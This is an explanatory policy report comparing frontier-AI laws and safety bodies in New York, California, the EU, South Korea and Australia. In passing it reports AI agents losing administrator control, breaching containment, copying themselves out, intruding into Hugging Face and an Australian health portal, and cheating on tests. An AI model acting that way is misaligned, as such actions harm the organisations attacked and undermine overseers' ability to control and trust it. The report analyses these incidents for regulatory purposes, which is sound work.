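The new office, Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and has experience handling confidential filings, including their reports of cyber incidents. DIGIT can write regulations and consider extra reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. Developers pay its running costs, so unlike CAISI it does not depend on a fixed government budget. But in September 2026 it had only just made its first full-time hire, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

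No large developer may build, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without registering. The form asks mainly for the company's owners, addresses and contacts. DIGIT cannot refuse registration on the grounds that a model is dangerous, so registration does not work like a licence. The penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of the unpaid fees, though few companies would want the publicity.

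New York's shorter deadline could matter a great deal. If it had applied to the loss of administrator control that OpenAI found on 5 July 2026, the report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the Hugging Face intrusion began. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen after the intrusion ended. However, the two states define an incident the same way, so a company that thinks it has nothing to report in California will think the same in New York.

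New York may yet get its own public tester. In November Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Its researchers will examine whether AI systems can be manipulated or produce dangerous results (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026). That funding is more than five times CAISI's annual budget, though it may have to last several years. But the RAISE Act gives the centre no right to see unreleased models, so for now it looks more like an academic laboratory than a safety evaluation body.

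### What went missing after SB 1047

California nearly had a much stronger law. In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047, which covered models that took at least $100 million worth of computing power to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, hire independent auditors every year, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An early version, in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would also have created a Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology to review developers' annual certifications and charge them fees. The division would not have tested models itself, and legislators replaced it with a smaller board before they passed the bill.

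Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. He thought that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This objection is fair, but it applies at least as well to SB 53, which has thresholds for computing power and revenue. The important difference is that SB 1047 could have stopped a release, whereas a developer can comply with SB 53 by describing a risk accurately and releasing the model anyway.

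After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended the "trust but verify" approach, but legislators then removed much of the verification from SB 53. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes made to satisfy opponents. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, still opposed it.

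### The first year

California law exempts developers' incident reports from public records requests, so nobody outside government can count those filed in 2026. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first anonymised summary until January 2027. Lawsuits would be easier to see, since the attorney general must go to court to collect a penalty.

The first prominent dispute came in February, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for hacking, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that were not in place. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Because a company writes its own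 framework, it is well placed to explain what the wording meant, and an attorney general would have trouble winning such a case unless the framework was unusually precise.

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the RAISE Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

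On 7 December California legislators proposed bills that would go much further. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes Assembly Bill 1 because he thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. He also supports the more aggressive SB 27, which would limit the share of computing power that companies devote to AI research and delay the use of new models in that research. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers a proposal to station independent auditors inside the companies, which would restore some of the verification that SB 53 lost. Newsom's term ends in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign any of these bills.

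### Federal attempts to override the states

A federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. In June 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president alone cannot strike down a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that SB 53 was unconstitutional or conflicted with federal law. New York narrowed its act to models developed, deployed or operating in the state, which MultiState thinks may help it survive such a challenge.

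The most serious threat to these laws is the draft Great American AI Act. It would block, for three years, state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Its sponsors had not formally introduced it by early December. If Congress passed a pre-emption clause without equivalent federal duties, no binding rules would replace the state ones.

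### Should states regulate a national-security risk?

The White House told Newsday that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation and leadership in AI. OpenAI's point about classified intelligence is a stronger argument for federal control, because the California and New York governments don't have that intelligence. A model released in California also reaches every other state, whose voters had no say in California's rules.

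Hochul called the federal approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". Newsom made a milder case for SB 53, citing the lack of a comprehensive federal framework, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. States also have to deal with the consequences of a disaster, and their emergency services would respond to an attack regardless of who should have regulated the model.

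California's and New York's laws have nearly the same text, and both let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by complying with an equivalent federal rule, if one ever exists. The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is therefore weak against the current laws. Even the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The remaining duplication is easy to reduce. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026), Keshav Narayan suggests that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

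The complaint would be much stronger against SB 27. A state can reasonably ask companies to publish their safety plans and report accidents without knowing any military secrets. But if California's legislature limited how fast companies do AI research, it would in effect set the pace for the whole country, because so many of the leading developers are based there.

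## The European Union: a regulator that can demand access to models

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers and gives a regulator the right to test their models. California and New York also put duties on developers, but gave nobody the right to test a model. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive), has been able to demand documents from a developer, test its models, order changes, take a model off the European market and fine the company. By early December it had publicly used only the mildest of these powers, the request for information.

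### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. It also required chatbots to tell people they were talking to a machine. General-purpose models have no fixed use, so the draft largely missed them, much as Britain's sector rules do. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, legislators added these models later, as generative AI spread.

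In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on models. France and Germany had promising developers of their own, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The compromise reached that December set two layers of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk" also have safety duties.

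The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties on models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them took effect in August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Which models pose systemic risk

Systemic risk is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces the definition of high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This threshold rises as the technology advances, as it does under the Bletchley Declaration's similar wording. Unlike California's SB 53, the Act sets no minimum number of deaths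 or dollar amount of damage.

A company can't easily apply that definition to a model it hasn't finished, so the Act adds a number. Under European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. This is a tenth of the American states' threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model from the first section took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the EU's safety duties cover it, although neither state law does. It would cross the line after this many training tokens:

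10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹²

The model meets the threshold after 4.2 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens, about two weeks into a 52-day run. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. A company that has planned its training run knows this beforehand, so the Commission should hear of the model before training ends.

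The small student model distilled from this one needed 7.2 × 10²³ operations. That probably makes it a general-purpose model, because the Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 use 10²³ operations as a rule of thumb (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). It is still far below the threshold for systemic risk.

The Act counts the computing used to produce synthetic training data, which should include the teacher's answers. Generating each token of those answers takes about 8 × 10¹¹ operations, and training the student on it adds a little more. The student would need about 11 trillion of these tokens to reach the threshold, nearly three-quarters as much text as was used in its pre-training. Distillation therefore remains a way to produce a strong model that stays under the threshold.

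The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers, among other things, the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion parameters active at a time and 14.8 trillion training tokens, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, so the systemic-risk rules would have applied to it only if the Commission had designated it. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides.

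The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. As chips improve, that cost falls and more companies cross the threshold, including some whose models are far from the frontier. The Commission can raise the threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary law that the Parliament and the member states can block. In California, only the legislature can raise the state's threshold.

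### What the developer has to do

*GPAI models*, a summary of the Act's provisions, lists the main duties in Article 55. A provider must evaluate its model, including through adversarial testing, and document the results. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, and track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. It must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and physical security for the machines that hold it. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, but these duties still apply if their models pose systemic risk.

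The AI Act is stronger than California's law because it requires developers to mitigate grave risks as well as describe them accurately. A developer that describes a grave risk and releases the model anyway has probably broken the Act, but this is uncertain because the Act does not define how much mitigation is enough. Developers do not need permission to release a model, so they must judge for themselves whether they have done enough, and the Commission may disagree afterwards.

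### From a question to a recall

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the AI Office can require a developer to hand over documents and answer questions. Article 92 lets the Office test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it, if the developer's answers are not enough to judge whether it has complied with the Act or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets unusually detailed rules for these tests. Access may extend to the model's weights, its source code, the machines that host it, and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission sets the deadline, can specify how fast the model must run, and can require the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity. The provider may not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation. Supplying a version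 that refuses to answer dangerous questions would presumably break that rule if the testers wanted to measure what the model knew. AISI, by contrast, has to negotiate for each of these terms.

Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it so that no new customers get it, or recall it from those who already have it. Recalling an open-weight model would only stop law-abiding European companies from using it.

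The implementing regulation adds a faster route for urgent cases. The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears, on a first look, to have broken the Act. This power is the nearest European equivalent to the letter that stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but the Act at least sets out the grounds in advance.

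The last enforcement step is a fine, which Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts at a maximum of €15 million or 3 per cent of global turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

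In the earlier example, a developer was a month from releasing a finished model that could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and none of the five British regulators had a clear way to stop the release. In the EU, the developer would already have had to notify the Commission of the model, and releasing it without strong safeguards would break the duty to mitigate. Once the Commission knew about the developer's tests, it could demand the results and block the model. But the developer might have no duty to send those results until release day, so the Commission could easily learn nothing of them before then unless an employee told it. It has now opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

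### The scientific panel and its alerts

The AI Office can also learn of a danger from its scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel can request information and formally warn the Office of a systemic risk. This warning, called a "qualified alert", must give reasons for suspecting that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk to the EU or meets the test for systemic risk. The Office can then use any of its powers, but doesn't have to.

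The members serve two-year terms in a personal capacity, and at most three can come from any one country, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. They include Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*. Their chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped write the comparison of 24 countries' readiness for AI incidents.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts during the year when the duties applied but most of the enforcement powers did not. That year began in August 2025, but there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten months.

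Since then the experts have mostly acted as advisers. At a special meeting on 9 October they discussed the summer's loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement. They then contributed questions for the AI Office to ask OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission mentions no formal alert in its accounts of the panel's meetings.

### The Code of Practice

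Article 55 is short and general. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with about a thousand participants. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs has to consider at least four risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also has to look for other risks specific to the model. For each risk, it defines tiers of measurable capability, including at least one the model has not yet reached. It has to explain which safeguards would make the risk acceptable at each tier, and it has to leave a margin for error. While a risk is unacceptable, the company must not continue developing, releasing or using the model.

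The British MPs complained that nobody has defined an unacceptable risk. The tiers only partly fill that gap, because each company sets its own thresholds. A company could, for example, write a tier for any model that triples a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task, so that a rise from 5 to 15 per cent would trigger stronger safeguards. A rival could set its threshold at a tenfold increase and also comply with the Code.

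Signatories must also let qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could become important because few organisations can do this work.

The company sends the AI Office a model report, with its evaluations and its reasons for accepting the risk, by the time it releases a model. It can send the full report up to 15 working days late if it submits an interim version first. The Office receives the report with only the redactions that national security law requires, while the public gets at most a summary.

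The report also includes at least five random samples of what the model did in each relevant test. These let the Office check for the cheating that AISI found, but only roughly. If a model cheated in 10 per cent of runs, the chance that five samples would include a case is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

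- Two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself out.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment.

These deadlines would have worked better than California's in the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI's staff linked their agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so a report was due by 25 July. If the loss of administrator control on 5 July was itself a serious breach, which a lawyer could dispute, the deadline was 10 July, the day before the intrusion began.

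### Who signed, and what signing changes

Roughly two dozen companies were on the first list of signatories in August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer signed.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the rule, which lets signatories rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a formal technical standard. Non-signatories must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signing therefore mainly changes how much a company has to explain. It may also reduce a fine, because the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account.

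The EU's voluntary commitments are stronger than Britain's or the White House's because a company that ignores the Code loses its easiest defence in a case where it could be fined 3 per cent of its turnover.

### What changed on 2 August 2026

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, did not delay any of this. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the package postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. When the European Commission proposed the changes, it noted that the duties on general-purpose models already applied. The Commission's official text marks every passage that the Omnibus amended and has no such marks in Article 51, so the 10²⁵ threshold is unchanged.

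The delay still matters for catastrophic risk. AI that helps run an electricity grid counts as high-risk, so the rules for grid operators that use it will not apply until December 2027. Until then, the EU will have to rely more on the chapter on models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies also got questions about copyright.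 If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

The Commission's language hardened in September, when spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about their agents' attacks on other organisations. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

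The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, confirms these requests. The companies had to list every case in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and describe what they had changed as a result. The Commission can ask for this without opening formal proceedings, and it has not announced any proceedings, model evaluations or fines.

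### Tests, prototypes and models kept out of Europe

Lawyers whom Constantin cites think the Act does not cover the summer's incidents. The basis for this view, set out in IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, is that the Act regulates models on the EU market and excludes those that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it markets them.

The argument works well for OpenAI's research prototype, but less well for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. The Commission can also get round the exemption, because a developer must assess the risks of the models it sells, and a containment failure is plainly relevant to that assessment, whichever version was involved. The question about what the companies had changed seems designed with this in mind. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, insists that the existing rules are adequate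 for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), but no court has had to decide the matter.

The same limit applies to evaluating a model before release, which Stan describes as one of the Commission's powers. The Commission may be able to do this when a company is about to launch in Europe. It would have much weaker grounds for evaluating a model that the company says it will only use internally, and OpenAI's trouble began with internal use.

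A developer can also keep a finished model out of Europe. Mythos 5.1 was released only to American organisations in September, and a model with no European customers is not on the European market. The research on delayed releases that Smith cited suggests that withholding is still the exception. But companies are most likely to withhold their most dangerous models, and if someone stole one, Europe would suffer too. The Commission has been reluctant to discuss the subject, and in September it would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

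Access to a restricted model has instead depended on the developer's goodwill. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Anthropic offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, before the AI Office could demand access.

American export law could conflict directly with EU law. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June would bar EU officials, along with other foreigners, from accessing a model. If the US government sent such a letter about a model already on sale in Europe, and the AI Office then demanded access, the developer might have to break one law to obey the other.

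### Thirty-six people

The unit responsible for evaluating frontier models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By an earlier official count, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and no enforcement duties.

The Commission has tried to make up the difference with contractors. Late in 2025 it hired the American testing company EquiStamp, the research organisation Epoch AI and METR to help its officials recognise models that might escape human control, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). The contracts were mostly for building tools that officials could use themselves.

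Using outside evaluators could be harder. When the Commission appoints an independent expert, it has to consider whether that expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. METR now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. Apollo Research also has an agreement with OpenAI, and one of its founders, Marius Hobbhahn, sits on the scientific panel. The rule does not automatically disqualify them, and there is good reason for it, given what happened when Gujarat's factories paid their own auditors. But the organisations best able to test frontier models got much of their skill by working with the companies that make them. If the Commission applies the rule strictly, the evaluators still eligible may lack experience.

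### Does legal power produce better knowledge?

The AI Office's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic are the most direct evidence that legal powers make a difference. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but these weren't enough. The AI Office could insist on more, whereas a body without legal powers would have had to accept the documents or complain in public. Its request for a list of every containment breach could reveal incidents that the companies never announced, but their answers are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it has.

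Reporting duties should help as well, though the first case is ambiguous. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese report on the start of enforcement, relays a complaint by Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators in the European Parliament, that the EU had learned of the hack from a company's blog post. Both accounts could be true if the notice came after the post, in which case the reporting duty did not give the EU its first warning of the hack.

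Britain's AISI has no legal powers and has to ask for access to models, while the AI Office can demand it. Yet AISI has published far more, and the AI Office has published nothing comparable to the Zero Energy tests. In December 2026, a reader would have learned much more about what the newest models could do from AISI than from the AI Office.

This comparison is harsh on the AI Office, which has had its powers for four months, while AISI has been testing models for three years. Voluntary access doesn't explain AISI's success, because CAISI also has voluntary access but, with an eighth of AISI's budget, has published very little in 2026. This difference suggests that what a government learns in an ordinary month depends more on money and staff than on the legal basis for its access.

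The law matters more when a government presses developers to withhold models. In September, a request from the White House was enough to interrupt AISI's supply of models. A developer selling a model in Europe would risk a large fine if it refused a formal European demand for that model, which gives it a reason and an excuse to resist pressure from Washington. Nobody has reported that the AI Office made such a demand, so this advantage is still theoretical.

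Legal powers might also make companies more guarded, though there is little sign of this so far. Mätzler, who represents AI providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative, and Virkkunen said in August that some developers got no formal request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. The powers may have encouraged that dialogue, since a company that answers an informal question well can avoid a formal one.

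Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, doubts that access is enough. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they are not required to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This is a fair criticism of the Code, under which each company sets its own tiers. It applies less to the AI Office's own evaluations, because the Office's testers, if there are enough of them, can choose different tasks and a stricter standard.

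Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the frontier companies. The teams could monitor internal use of unreleased models, which the research exemption and the model reports leave mostly unexamined. Putting four people in each of five companies would take 20 of the unit's 36 staff.

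## South Korea and Australia: safety institutes beside light regulation

South Korea and Australia regulate AI more lightly than the EU. Each has a small safety institute that tests models but has no power over the companies that make them. South Korea also has a general AI law, but few models reach the threshold at which its safety duties begin. Australia had no such law when its institute opened in early 2026. In November, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health statistics portal, ministers announced that they would write a law for frontier developers.

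### South Korea's duties for the largest models

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the Act's rules into three tracks: transparency for generative and "high-impact" AI, wider governance duties for high-impact systems, and safety requirements for frontier models. The law firm Shin & Kim gives recruitment and loan screening as examples of high-impact fields. The high-impact rules depend on what a system is for, so they don't cover general models, for much the same reason that Britain's sector rules don't.

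Under the frontier duties in Article 32, a company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science minister. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials describe this as a world first. That is true only among countries, because the EU's duties on models had applied since the previous August and California's for three weeks.

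As ZDNet Korea explained in November 2026, the Act's enforcement decree applies Article 32 only to a system that meets all three of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations in total.
- It uses the most advanced AI technology.
- It could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

A developer can calculate the first condition, but the other two require judgement, so a company whose model passes 10²⁶ could still argue that it is exempt. Earlier drafts seem to have covered more systems. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT issues package of regulations* describes them as also including those "otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk", which might have let the ministry regulate a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

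The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ total operations in a training run. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* mistakenly gives it as 10²⁶ operations per second, which is a measure of computer speed and far beyond what any computer can reach. It correctly says that one system can be both "high-performance" and "high-impact" and so face two sets of duties.

The 400-billion-parameter model from the first section reached only 36 per cent of the threshold, so Article 32 does not cover it. The leading Korean models are smaller still. SK Telecom's A.X K1, one of the country's largest when it came out around the start of 2026, has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion at a time, and it trained on about 10 trillion tokens:

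6 × (3.3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is 2 per cent of the threshold, so for now the duties could only fall on foreign developers. When the Act took effect, the science ministry said it knew of no model anywhere that met the conditions. Yet months earlier, outside analysts had thought a few models were above 10²⁶. Officials may have thought those models failed one of the other conditions, or they may have lacked the figures, which developers seldom publish. Models have grown since, and it is unclear whether the ministry now considers any covered.

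### A year without fines

The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the earliest could come in late January 2027. Until then it intends to investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. A grace period is reasonable for a small company working out how to label AI-generated images, but harder to justify for the few companies that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, all of which already publish safety policies.

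The end of the grace period will have a limited effect. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in every half-minute. The ministry must first investigate a breach of Article 32 and order the company to stop or correct it, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores the order.

Companies may comply anyway, since few want a public dispute with the government of a large market. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, published by the US International Trade Administration, advises American companies to assess their compliance before launching a product in Korea. Large foreign providers must also appoint a representative in the country to submit their Article 32 results, which gives the ministry at least a local contact.

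### The Korean institute and the minister

The Korean AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 in Seongnam, near Seoul. It is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026), a Korean newspaper report on a visit to the institute, describes a platform for evaluating models that staff demonstrated. Staff test recent Korean and foreign models for dangers in cyber security, national security and the behaviour of autonomous agents.

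The host laboratory gives a small institute access to engineers, computers and administrators that it would otherwise have to find itself. The arrangement also has drawbacks, because the laboratory develops its own AI and depends on money from the science ministry, whose main job in this field is to help Korean AI companies grow. The institute has a firmer legal basis than AISI because the AI Basic Act provides for it and lists its tasks, which include supporting the safety work that Article 32 requires. The list does not include a right to obtain a model.

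If the institute tested the 400-billion-parameter model already on sale in Korea and found that it could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, its staff could tell the developer and the ministry. But the Act would give the ministry no grounds to respond, because the developer would not have broken any duty under it. Article 32 does not apply because the model is below the compute threshold, and a general chatbot is not in one of the high-impact fields.

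The developer of a model above the threshold would have to assess the danger and file the results, and the minister could ask the institute whether they were credible. If the developer had skipped the assessment or done nothing about the risk, the minister could order it to comply. But a developer that had assessed the risk honestly and taken some precautions could argue that it had met its duty, and the Act gives the minister no clear power to withhold the model because the precautions were too weak.

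Korean legislators have noticed at least part of this problem. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counted nine bills proposed between 22 June and 3 August to amend the Act. One, from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Another, from Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party, would require companies to set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance.

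The designation bill would do the most for the institute. If the state could designate a model because it was dangerous, whatever its training compute, it would need evidence of the danger, most obviously a test result. The second bill deals with a different weakness. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that at an event in Seoul in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won criticised the Act for leaving unclear who has to manage which AI systems and who is responsible when an AI acts on its own and causes harm.

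Money is another constraint. The science ministry's draft budget for 2027 has 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust, according to figures obtained by the legislator Lee Ju-hee and reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). That is about £15 million, less than a quarter of AISI's funding, and it also has to pay for work on deepfakes and ethics. The same budget has 6.1 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure, 224 times as much. In 2024 the ratio was 36 to 1. The ratio overstates the neglect of safety, because chips cost far more than testers, and the safety budget did grow by 36 per cent. Still, the amount of AI the state pays for is growing much faster than its ability to check it.

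### Australia drops its guardrails

Australia nearly adopted stricter rules than South Korea. In September 2024 its industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI. Developers and deployers would have had to manage risks, test their systems before and after release, allow for human oversight, keep records and show that they had complied. The proposal covered high-risk uses and, separately, advanced general-purpose models, on the grounds that nobody could foresee all their uses. It had no compute threshold, so it would probably have covered the 400-billion-parameter model.

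Husic lost his post after the May 2025 election. That August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic reform, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had worked out where existing law fell short. The December 2025 National AI Plan left them out. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, makes each organisation responsible for the harms of the AI it develops or uses, and promises to update existing laws where needed.

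The case for this approach was much the same as Britain's in 2023, and the approach also left some dangers with no regulator responsible for them. To address that gap, the plan included a new AI Safety Institute. Tim Ayres, Husic's successor, said it fulfilled a commitment Australia had made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Creating the institute required no legislation. In *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, a submission the government later released, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked ministers only to "note" how officials planned to set it up.

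### A large remit and a small budget

Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the industry department and has no enforcement powers. Its three stated goals are to test new models and applications, to support regulators and agencies, and to influence how companies and governments handle AI. Gadens' *Australia launches AI Safety Institute and releases National AI Plan* wrongly called it a "watchdog" that would make sure companies complied with Australian law.

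The Australian institute's budget is A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. AAP's *AI on a budget* compares this with A$120 million a year for AISI, 16 times as much. If each specialist cost A$250,000 a year, the Australian budget would pay for 30 people, with nothing left for computers. Senator David Pocock asked in a hearing why the budget was so modest, and Ayres defended the institute but did not expand it.

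ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, described the institute's remit as significant and listed harms already affecting Australians, including scams, voice cloning, apps that produce fake nude images and chatbots that have isolated teenagers. In July 2026 ministers added a list of "safety priorities", among them workplace safety, privacy reform and unfair pricing. The legal scholar Henry Fraser welcomed the energy but questioned whether the plan was coherent (Fraser, 2026, *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*). These are all real problems, but most already have a regulator. If the institute spent its first years helping those regulators, it would have little time left for catastrophic risks such as those involving pathogens.

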